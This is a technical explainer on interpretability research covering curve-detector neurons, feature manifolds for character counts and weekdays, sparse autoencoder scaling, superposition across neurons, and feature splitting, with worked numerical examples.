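The best-studied example of such a group in an artificial network is ten neurons in InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured how these neurons respond to the angle of a curve by rotating photographs that activate them and recording the whole group's activations at each angle. Each neuron's tuning curve was a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) therefore calls orientation a "tuning dimension" of these neurons, meaning a property of the image that changes as the activations change.

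Photographs rarely contain clean curves of known size, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial ones and varied their orientation and curvature separately. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and brightness, colour and texture had little effect. They responded over a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, which makes sense because a tight arc contains more orientations (a full circle contains all of them). Sharp angles activated the neurons less than rounded ones. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

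A neuron that responds to drawn curves may also respond to something else in real images. To check, one of the researchers sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the preferred orientation. Weaker ones often came from curves that were too flat or rotated slightly from that orientation, and the most negative inputs to the ReLU came from curves rotated more than 45° from it. A weak activation is therefore ambiguous in the same way as in the two-neuron example.

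However, the neuron rarely fired strongly. It fired in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly were labelled as having no curve. When images are weighted by how strongly they activate the neuron, those with clear or imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the total. Cammarata and colleagues traced many of the remaining activations to faint curves that the labeller had missed. This is plausible, but one person labelled the images for only one neuron, so there is less evidence that these neurons have no second function than that they are tuned to orientation.

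The sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), tested whether the researchers understood how the network computes these responses. They built curve neurons with weights set by hand, and these responded much like the ones the network had learned, across a range of curve radii and orientations.

The tuning curves of the ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. This is partly because the same layer has "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations and help fill the gaps. A double curve neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of its two orientations is present, but it can contribute to a population code if other neurons resolve the ambiguity.

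In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to look for the missing orientations. She trained them on activations from the network's early layers and tested the latents with the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. One double-curve neuron contributed mainly to three latents, one for each of its two orientations and one that responded to both. When Gorton trained more SAEs with a heavier penalty on activity, the double latent weakened and the other two strengthened, so the double latent may have been a flaw of the first SAE.

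Gorton calls this a very early report and relies on examples. Also, a latent for a missing angle doesn't have to correspond to a separate detector in the network. In the two-neuron example, an SAE could learn a latent for 45° by combining both neurons equally. This latent would look like a newly discovered curve detector, although the two neurons already encoded that angle.

### Counting characters in a line of text

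Language models also have to track continuous or nearly continuous quantities. Emails and court rulings often have a line break after a fixed number of characters. To predict these breaks, a model must compute the current line's length, the document's usual line length, and whether the next word fits. It must work out these lengths from tokens, which carry no explicit character counts.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and added new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

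They then searched a dictionary of 10 million latents for ones that depend on the number of characters since the last line break. Ten latents had smooth tuning curves for this count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between about 45 and 65. Two of them were active for most counts. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges, as do biological neurons that respond to larger numbers.

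The ten latents describe a single curve in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within these dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve. A curve or surface like this, whose points represent values of a variable, is called a feature manifold. The latents mark places along the curve, and mixing two or three neighbouring latents closely approximates the points between them.

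A linear probe, which reads a single direction, could predict the count very well (R² = 0.985), but a curve in several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without making any vector very long. If all 150 counts lay along one direction, either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous.

Curving also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. As a simplified example, suppose the model represents a count of i characters by a unit vector at an angle of i degrees, and a line width of k by a unit vector at k degrees. Their dot product is cos(k − i), which is largest when the line is full. If an attention head first rotates the count vector by 5 degrees, the dot product is largest when 5 characters remain. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing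 with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something close to this rotation. Each head responds most at a different distance from the end of the line. A single head's output can be ambiguous, and one head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The outputs of three heads together distinguish all the distances that matter, much as the second neuron in the angle example distinguishes 30° from −30°.

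Several interventions tested this account:

- Setting the dimensions that encode the character count to zero greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.
- In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only the six dimensions was enough.
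- Inserting "@@" disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers chose this string because it has a special role in listings of changes to code, where some of the counting heads attend to it instead of to the previous line break. Most of 180 two-character strings had only moderate effects, and many of the most disruptive ones also drew attention away from the line break.

The first two interventions show that the model uses this part of the residual stream. The third is a good test because the proposed mechanism predicts a specific error. But none of them concerns individual neurons. The tuning curves belong to latents, and attention heads build the curve by adding their outputs. The study is therefore strong evidence that a language model uses a distributed code for a continuous variable, but it doesn't show that a group of MLP neurons carries such a code.

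T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, also found latents with hill-shaped tuning curves for position. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the descriptions, because ten latents that all fire in line-broken text can easily get the same vague label.

### Numbers, dates and days of the week

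Models often represent other ordered quantities as curves too. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why months form a circle in many models and years form a smooth curve. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this regularity produces such shapes in word embeddings. Numbers have a more complicated code. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), language models represent them with components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so a unit tuned to a number's last digit could respond to 1987 and 1997 but not to 1990.

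Some uses of a date need less detail. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that a single dimension in a 7-billion-parameter model encodes the verb tense that goes with a year. Choosing between "was" and "will be" only requires knowing whether the year is in the past or the future. A model can therefore encode the same variable simply for one purpose and in more detail for another.

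A smooth curve through a set of activations doesn't prove that the network represents a continuous variable. The days of the week form a ring in many models, but the points between Monday and Tuesday might correspond to something, such as Monday evening, or to nothing. Joshua Engels and co-authors had earlier found that phrases for times of day shift the representation slightly towards the neighbouring day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along fitted curves of this kind and found that distances along the curve matched changes in the model's output.

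Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the points between the days on the ring, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the activation around the ring changed the model's behaviour smoothly at layer 28, near the output, but in steps at layer 2, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

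With prompts that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to one of the two days' angles, so these prompts did not fill the gaps either. The activation moved towards the centre of the ring as the prompt favoured one day less strongly. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than with a definite day. Here the angle encodes the day and the distance from the centre encodes something like confidence, similar to θ and s in the two-neuron example.

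Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described as seven separate states. They acknowledge that weekdays are unusually likely to be encoded this way because there are only seven of them. By contrast, real text contains every character count from 1 to 150, so the averages themselves trace the curve and researchers don't have to interpolate across large gaps.

### Why a larger dictionary can find more latents for one variable

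If a network encodes an angle as a point on a circle, an SAE can reconstruct these points with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, just as four ReLU neurons cover the circle. It can also use many latents that each fire on a short arc. A point on the unit circle at 45° activates two of the four axis latents at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing at 45° needs an activation of only 1. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on total activation, so extra latents at intermediate angles can reduce the loss.

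In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. As they increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a smaller arc and the loss kept falling slightly. The loss didn't level off until the SAE had dozens of latents on the circle. A researcher who didn't know about the circle might mistake the additional latents for new features, when they only divide one variable more finely. Latents used this way are also unavailable for rarer features.

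To estimate how serious this could become, Michaud and colleagues treat training as the problem of dividing N latents among the network's features. If feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of the data and gets nᵢ latents, which leave a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when the feature is present, the best division minimises

Σ pᵢ·Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent, and more latents don't improve its reconstruction. If all features are like this, an SAE with N latents finds the N most common features. The result can be very different if extra latents keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly from one feature to the next, and a small β means that the loss falls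 slowly as latents are added. The best division then gives feature i a number of latents proportional to

i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the most common feature would take about 30 per cent of all latents, and a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features when β was much smaller than α.

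Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, whose values nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from public SAEs for Gemma models. The frequency of the latents in these SAEs falls with their rank to the power −0.57 to −0.74, which they take to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate doesn't support the worrying case. A more speculative estimate, from how the loss of language models falls with their size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. On artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which would be low enough to produce the worrying case if real manifolds were like these spheres.

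But all the points on these spheres were the same distance from the centre, which corresponds to a feature that always has the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent has a fixed threshold, so it can't cover the same short arc at every strength. For example, a latent that fires when a point's component along the latent's direction exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of that direction at strength 1, 63 degrees at strength 2, and nothing at strength 0.5. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and regard this case as their best argument that manifolds may not be a serious problem, but they leave the question open for real SAEs.

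Evidence from real models is mixed. If many latents covered one simple curve, neighbouring latents should have almost parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in a Gemma model. They found more in InceptionV1, but some of those may be duplicates. In the line-length study, dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar tuning curves for the character count, which suggests that larger dictionaries don't always divide a variable more finely. Some latents also differed in how they responded to line width. One latent for about 20 to 45 characters fired at all line widths, while another fired mainly in documents with long lines.

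Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more fragmentation in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct the curves for variables such as years, temperatures and colours. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. For years, some latents fired on one decade and others on every year with the same last digit, and they overlapped considerably. This shows that SAEs can use more latents than necessary for one variable, but not that the number keeps growing with dictionary size, as it does in the scaling model's worst case.

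Bhalla and colleagues also tried to identify which latents belong to the same variable. Comparing the latents' directions did not work well, because the directions for distant values can be unrelated. Comparing when the latents fire worked better. Latents for the same variable may fire together, or one may be consistently silent when another is active, as expected for Monday and Thursday. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, this approach recovered the three groups. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless consider it unreliable in general, because many latents respond to more than one variable.

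## Superposition and combinations: shared codes that are not copies

In a group of curve detectors, each neuron prefers a different value of the same variable. Neurons that otherwise have nothing in common can also share a feature. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, can produce such groups. A few neurons together then identify the feature reliably, though no single one does.

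### Three neurons for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues describe what they believe is the first example of superposition in a real language model. In an early layer of Pythia-1B, three neurons respond to the phrase "social security". The model has to detect the phrase as a unit because the two words arrive as separate tokens and mean something different apart. Each neuron responds more strongly to the phrase than to either word in other combinations. But each also fires on many unrelated word sequences, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", so none reliably detects the phrase alone. The sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations they observed.

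Some made-up activations show how this can work:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Unrelated phrase A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Unrelated phrase C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Every neuron responds more strongly to some wrong phrase than to the right one. But these wrong phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the responses to any one of them add up to less than 9. With only two of the neurons, there would be little or no gap between the totals for the right phrase and the strongest wrong one.

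If the three neurons were copies, they would also fire on the same wrong inputs, and their sum would separate the phrase from other text no better than one neuron does. The sum does better, which is good evidence that they are not copies. Like any probing result, though, this doesn't show that the model uses the sum.

### Finding the neurons with k-sparse probes

A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, and the hard part of building one is choosing them. A layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, so there are about 92 billion possible sets of three.

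Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose k neurons for a probe. The simplest scores each neuron separately by how much its average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. Another trains a probe on a large set of neurons, discards those with the smallest weights, and repeats until k remain. The most thorough is an exact search, which can prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better.

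The simple method did nearly as well as the exact search. The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). Averaged over all their models and features, three neurons chosen by the simple method scored 0.867, three chosen by the exact search scored 0.876, and three random neurons scored 0.663. However, the exact search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in average activation. Both methods could therefore miss a neuron that hardly responds to a phrase but helps by cancelling another neuron's false alarms.

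The choice of examples mattered more. For each of 21 two-word phrases, the dataset had 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 in which the first word preceded a different word, and 4,000 in which the second word followed a different one. Many single neurons almost perfectly separated the passages ending in the phrase from the others. These neurons also activated on unrelated sequences, but the researchers found those only when they looked at a much wider range of text, because the dataset had left them out.

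It is also hard to say how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but many others were still quite accurate individually. As the researchers let the probe use more neurons, its loss fell steadily and then levelled off at a fairly clear point. They suggest this point might indicate how many neurons the model uses for the phrase, which may be more than a probe needs for near-perfect accuracy.

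### Why spread a feature over several neurons?

Superposition alone doesn't require several neurons per feature. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one neuron could encode both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels, and later layers could use the rest of the context to determine which was present. Spreading each feature across several neurons helps when the context isn't enough to distinguish them.

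Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and assigns 10 of them at random to each feature. An active feature turns on all its neurons. A later layer averages the activations of a feature's 10 neurons and treats the feature as present if the average is at least half its full value. If the feature is absent but one other feature is active, the false signal depends on how many neurons the two features share:

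| Shared neurons | False signal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 40% | about 1 in a million |
| 5 or more | 50% or more | under 1 in 100 million |

If each feature instead had a single random neuron, the other feature would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same one, which would produce a false signal at 100 per cent strength. Average interference is lower with single neurons, at 0.1 per cent of the full signal compared with 1 per cent. However, a threshold can remove many small errors but not a false signal identical to the real one.

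If 100,000 features were spread across 1,000 neurons, with one neuron per feature, about 5 million pairs of features would be impossible to tell apart. With 10 neurons per feature, only about 40 of the 5 billion pairs would share half their neurons or more. But each neuron would be harder to interpret, because it would help encode about 1,000 features instead of 100.

The random code's advantage depends on few features being active at once, because the false signals from active features add up. With five other features active, the chance of a false detection is about 1 in 8,000 for the random code and 1 in 200 for single neurons. With 20, it is about 1 in 20 for the random code and 1 in 50 for single neurons. Raising the threshold from half to nine tenths would lower the random code's chance to about 1 in 5,000, but the later layer could then miss a weakly active feature.

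Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network has to avoid detecting the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to recognise both without mistaking them for one very strong feature. Simultaneous interference is harder to handle but much less common if features are rare. It never occurs for two-word phrases, because only one such phrase can end at a given token. Phrases are also either present or absent, so a later layer can ignore weak signals.

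French suits this kind of code less well because the evidence for it may build up gradually, and a later layer couldn't easily distinguish weak evidence of French from interference by another feature. This may be why apparently monosemantic neurons are easier to find for languages than for phrases.

The weights provide some indirect evidence of superposition. In the Pythia models, the combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases is much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these layers use more superposition. But the universal neurons in GPT-2 have the same combination, and many of them seem to detect a single word, so we can't use this pattern alone to distinguish superposition from neurons that detect single words.

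### Computing with shared neurons

The random code only shows that a layer can store many features. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and this limits how many it can use.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show how to do this for the logical AND of two features, such as "the previous word is *social*" and "this word is *security*". Their method for ANDs whose inputs each feed only a few others gives every AND its own random set of neurons and connects both inputs to all of them. With inputs x and y that are 0 or 1, each neuron in the set computes

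ReLU(x + y − 1)

which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. A later step averages over the set, and a threshold removes the interference from overlapping sets, as in the random code. All the neurons in a set therefore do the same computation for this AND, but each also takes part in many other sets.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), each neuron helps compute many ANDs rather than being reserved for a particular one. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two inputs in its subset are active. The average output of the neurons that read two particular inputs indicates whether both are active.

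For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5 per cent chance of reading any given input. About 25 neurons then read both inputs in any pair. If only those two inputs are active, all 25 neurons have an activation of 1. If one of them is active along with an unrelated input, only the neurons that also read the unrelated input fire, so the average activation across the 25 is about 0.05. The 10,000 neurons together encode all 499,500 pairwise ANDs, and each neuron helps encode many of them.

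Small errors would build up if a network repeated such steps over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the interference. They prove that a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit that has about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit get close to d², which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes to their applying a threshold after every stage.

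No method could let a layer of d neurons compute many more than d² ANDs from an arbitrary list, because the weights have to encode which inputs each AND combines. With 100,000 inputs there are about 5 billion possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 32 bits. A layer with 1,000 neurons and a million 8-bit weights can hold 8 million bits, which is enough for at most about 250,000 ANDs. The layer can represent far more features than it can compute, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

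These results assume that features are either on or off and that only a few are on at a time. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant share of the features in real networks are this sparse.

They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already encodes all pairwise ANDs in a form that a linear probe can read. A probe can therefore find a feature that the network never learned and doesn't use. This seems unlikely to explain the "social security" neurons, because the readout in the proof combines every neuron in the layer, not just three. It is a stronger reason to doubt features that can be detected only by a probe that reads hundreds of neurons.

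### Shared codes in trained networks

Training can produce codes like these, at least in small networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer to evaluate logical formulas and examined the signs of the weights. In networks that had learned to combine two inputs, both inputs often had the same pattern of positive weights across a set of neurons, as in the construction for ANDs. With longer formulas, accuracy broke down once the network no longer had room for the necessary sets of neurons, and the network did not seem to learn another method.

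Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, of which two were active on average. Five to seven neurons encoded each input, and each neuron helped encode 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the set of neurons identifies the input, they took the activation values produced by one input and placed them on the neurons of another input with an equally large set. The network's strongest output was then always the one for the second input. Each set of neurons therefore works like a codeword, in which the choice of neurons matters more than their exact activation values.

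The particular sets seem fairly arbitrary. The researchers replaced them with random sets of five neurons, adjusted to reduce overlaps and use every neuron about equally often. A simplified network using these random sets had only 12 per cent more loss than the trained one. By comparison, a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has about 28 times the loss.

But the network spread its features only when the training loss was the fourth power of the error, or another power above 2. Higher powers penalise one large error more than several small ones, which favours handling all inputs moderately well. With the usual squared error, the network learned half the inputs and ignored the other half, as the comparison network does. In 2025, Heimersheim and other co-authors had already found that the original version of this task didn't lead to computation in superposition. Language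 models are trained with a different loss on features of very unequal importance, so we can't infer from this experiment how often they would use such codes.

### In what sense is a shared code redundant?

The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times, so the receiver can correct a single error by taking the majority. More efficient codes instead add check bits that each depend on several bits of the message, so the receiver can work out a missing bit from the others. Copies of a neuron resemble the repetition code, and the random code resembles the code with check bits. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes a similar property in high-dimensional codes. These codes spread each item over every component of a vector, and any subset of the components represents the same item, only less precisely.

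Suppose again that 1,000 neurons encode 100,000 features, using 10 neurons for each feature, and that 20 features are active at a time. Each neuron then fires about 18 per cent of the time. The table shows how the probability that a feature is present depends on what we know about its neurons.

| Evidence | Probability that the feature is present |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| One of its neurons fires | 0.11% |
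| Nine of its neurons fire, and the tenth is missing | 99.9% |
| All ten of its neurons fire | 99.98% |

The code is redundant in that losing one neuron hardly matters, but one neuron can't stand in for the rest because it carries almost no information about the feature. Two of the feature's neurons have only about 10 of their 1,000 features in common, and their activations have a correlation of about 0.01, so a search for near-duplicates wouldn't find them. Someone might conclude from ablating one of them that it had a copy, or from comparing their activations that they were unrelated.

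The layer also has no spare neurons, since removing any one takes a tenth of the signal from about 1,000 features. Silencing all 10 of a feature's neurons to delete it would weaken about 9,600 others, or nearly a tenth of the total. In an ordinary error-correcting code, the extra bits mainly protect against outside noise, but here much of the noise comes from the other features. The same margin protects a feature against both this interference and the loss of a neuron, so a layer that encodes more features can tolerate losing fewer neurons.

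### Unions and compositions

When a few neurons together detect a feature that no single neuron detects well, superposition is only one possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues describe two others. The feature may be a union of narrower features. In Pythia-6.9B, they found separate neurons for the names of athletes in different sports, which together could detect athletes in general. The feature may also be a composition of broader features that occur together. They found neurons for whether a person is female and whether a person is alive, and suggest that a model would probably encode "living female soccer player" by combining these with a neuron for soccer.

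Co-activation distinguishes a union from superposition. In a union, different neurons fire on different examples, so a baseball player activates the baseball neuron and a basketball player activates the basketball neuron. In superposition, by contrast, the neurons in a feature's code should fire together on each example. If the neurons for "athlete" rarely fire on the same athlete, the label "athlete" probably covers several of the network's features.

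Co-activation can't distinguish superposition from composition, because all the neurons fire together in both cases. A living female soccer player activates the neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer", just as "social security" activates all three of its neurons. The two cases differ in what else each neuron responds to. The "female" neuron also fires on women who don't play soccer, a related and easily described group, whereas the "social security" neurons also fire on phrases with no apparent connection. What counts as related is partly subjective. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons plausibly encodes one feature, but there is no agreed rule for harder cases.

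Precision and recall can help show whether a neuron's feature is narrower or broader than a given label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people, including 100 athletes split equally among five sports. If the baseball neuron fires on all 20 baseball players and nobody else, its precision as a detector of athletes is 100 per cent, but its recall is 20 per cent. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron's feature is narrower than the label. Now suppose 10 of the 1,000 people are living female soccer players, and the neuron for "female" fires on 300 women, including those 10. As a detector of living female soccer players, its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is about 3 per cent. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron's feature is broader than the label.

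But a polysemantic neuron that fired on the same 10 soccer players and 290 people with nothing in common would have the same scores. Indeed, all the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision. So these scores can support the idea of a union, but they can't distinguish a broad feature from superposition.

The scores also depend on the dataset and its labels. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to affect the score. The athlete neurons also responded to their sports in general, not just to athletes' names, except the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

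Whether two French neurons seem to fire together also depends on the length of text over which researchers average their activations. If one neuron fires on French nouns and another on French verbs, they rarely fire on the same token. But nearly every French passage contains both nouns and verbs, so both neurons have high average activations over the passage and seem to fire together. Gurnee and colleagues relied on such averages to search for French neurons, so they also recorded activations token by token to check that they hadn't merely found a neuron for French nouns.

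## Feature splitting in models and in sparse autoencoders

Feature splitting is the replacement of one broad unit, such as a unit for French, with several more specific ones, such as units for French nouns and French verbs. Researchers use the term for two comparisons. In the first, a larger network has several specific neurons where a smaller network has one broad neuron. In the second, a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) has several latents where a smaller SAE trained on the same network has one. The network is unchanged in the second comparison, so the extra latents may reflect the SAE more than the network.

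### Splitting in larger models

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and co-authors described a smaller language model that had one broad neuron for hexadecimal text, the base-16 notation that programmers use, and a larger model that had several more specific ones. The claim is that the larger model covers the same inputs with narrower neurons. Researchers train the two models separately, so no neuron literally divides.

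In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to study how model size affects the number of neurons per feature. They tested over 100 features in the seven Pythia models. For each feature, they started with a probe on 256 neurons, reduced the number step by step to one, and recorded the highest F1 score across layers.

For some features, including many facts about people, only the larger models had a single neuron that detected the feature well. Other features, such as parts of speech and two-word phrases, needed about the same number of neurons at every model size. Some of the simplest properties of text needed fewer neurons in the smallest models than in the larger ones, as we would expect if the larger models had split those features.

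Gurnee and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that two processes occur as models get larger. Larger models learn more of the rare features, so a feature can gain a neuron of its own. They also have room for finer distinctions, so a broad neuron can become unnecessary. In their example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

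If a larger model splits a feature that a smaller model encodes in one neuron, single-neuron probes should do worse in the larger model. For example, if three neurons each fire on a different third of the capitalised tokens and on nothing else, the best single neuron has an F1 score of 0.5. The three neurons together could score 1, as could the smaller model's one broad neuron.

A lower score in a larger model could also mean that the feature has moved into superposition. A high score doesn't rule out splitting, because a larger model could have both the broad neuron and the specific ones. Better evidence of splitting would be if different kinds of input that activate the same neuron in the small model activate different neurons in the large model.

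### Why SAE training can favour splitting

Trenton Bricken and co-authors described the second kind of splitting in 2023, in SAEs for a one-layer language model. Their larger dictionaries contained finer versions of latents from the smaller ones, including dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. An SAE can reduce its loss by using more latents than the network has features, so these latents don't by themselves show that the network has dozens of "P" features that the smaller dictionaries couldn't separate.

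A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can gain from splitting features. Suppose a network has two independent features, A and B, each present 20 per cent of the time. Each has its own direction, and the network adds the directions when both features are present. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs every activation perfectly. So does an SAE with three latents that are never active together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both.

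The first SAE has 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 latents active on average, and the second has 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours the second, even though the network has only two features.

A penalty on total activation has the same effect because one latent in the combined direction needs less activation than two separate latents, as with points on a circle. For two perpendicular directions of length 1, the average total activation is about 0.38 with three latents and 0.40 with two.

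In this example a fourth latent would add no benefit, because the network produces only three different nonzero activations. But ten features that can each be present or absent have 1,023 combinations with at least one present, so a large dictionary has many more opportunities to benefit from extra latents.

The same incentive can split a broad latent into narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the network represents a comma by adding a "punctuation" direction and a "comma" direction, a single latent can supply both. The "punctuation" direction then helps reconstruct every punctuation mark but has no latent of its own. Someone who looked through the dictionary would not find it, even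 though the network might use "punctuation" as a single feature. Bussmann and colleagues use "splitting" only for cases like this and call the A-and-B case "composition", while other researchers call both splitting.

### Choosing the shorter description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations, rather than the sparsest one. Imagine sending someone the latents' activations for each token. With fewer active latents, there are fewer numbers to send. With a larger dictionary, however, it takes more bits to specify which latents are active. If L latents are active out of D, and each activation takes B bits, the description needs at most about

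L·(B + log₂ D)

bits. A typical SAE for GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per activation, needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The formula gives about 2,000 bits for this dictionary. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The typical SAE has the shortest description in either case, although it has an advantage in this comparison because it reconstructs only 93 per cent of the variance.

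For latents that are simply on or off, the cost is easier to state. A latent that is active with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. In the A-and-B example, two latents cost 2·H(0.20) = 1.44 bits, and three cost 2·H(0.16) + H(0.04) = 1.51 bits. Description length therefore favours the dictionary with one latent per feature, and sparsity favours the other. The result changes if A and B tend to occur together. The table keeps each feature at 20 per cent and varies how often both are present.

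| Both present | Correlation of A and B | Active latents: two / three | Bits: two / three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 1.44 / 1.51 |
| 8% | 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 1.44 / 1.46 |
| 12% | 0.5 | 0.40 / 0.28 | 1.44 / 1.33 |

The three-latent dictionary is always sparser, but its description is shorter only when both features occur together more than about 8.7 per cent of the time, a little over twice the rate expected by chance.

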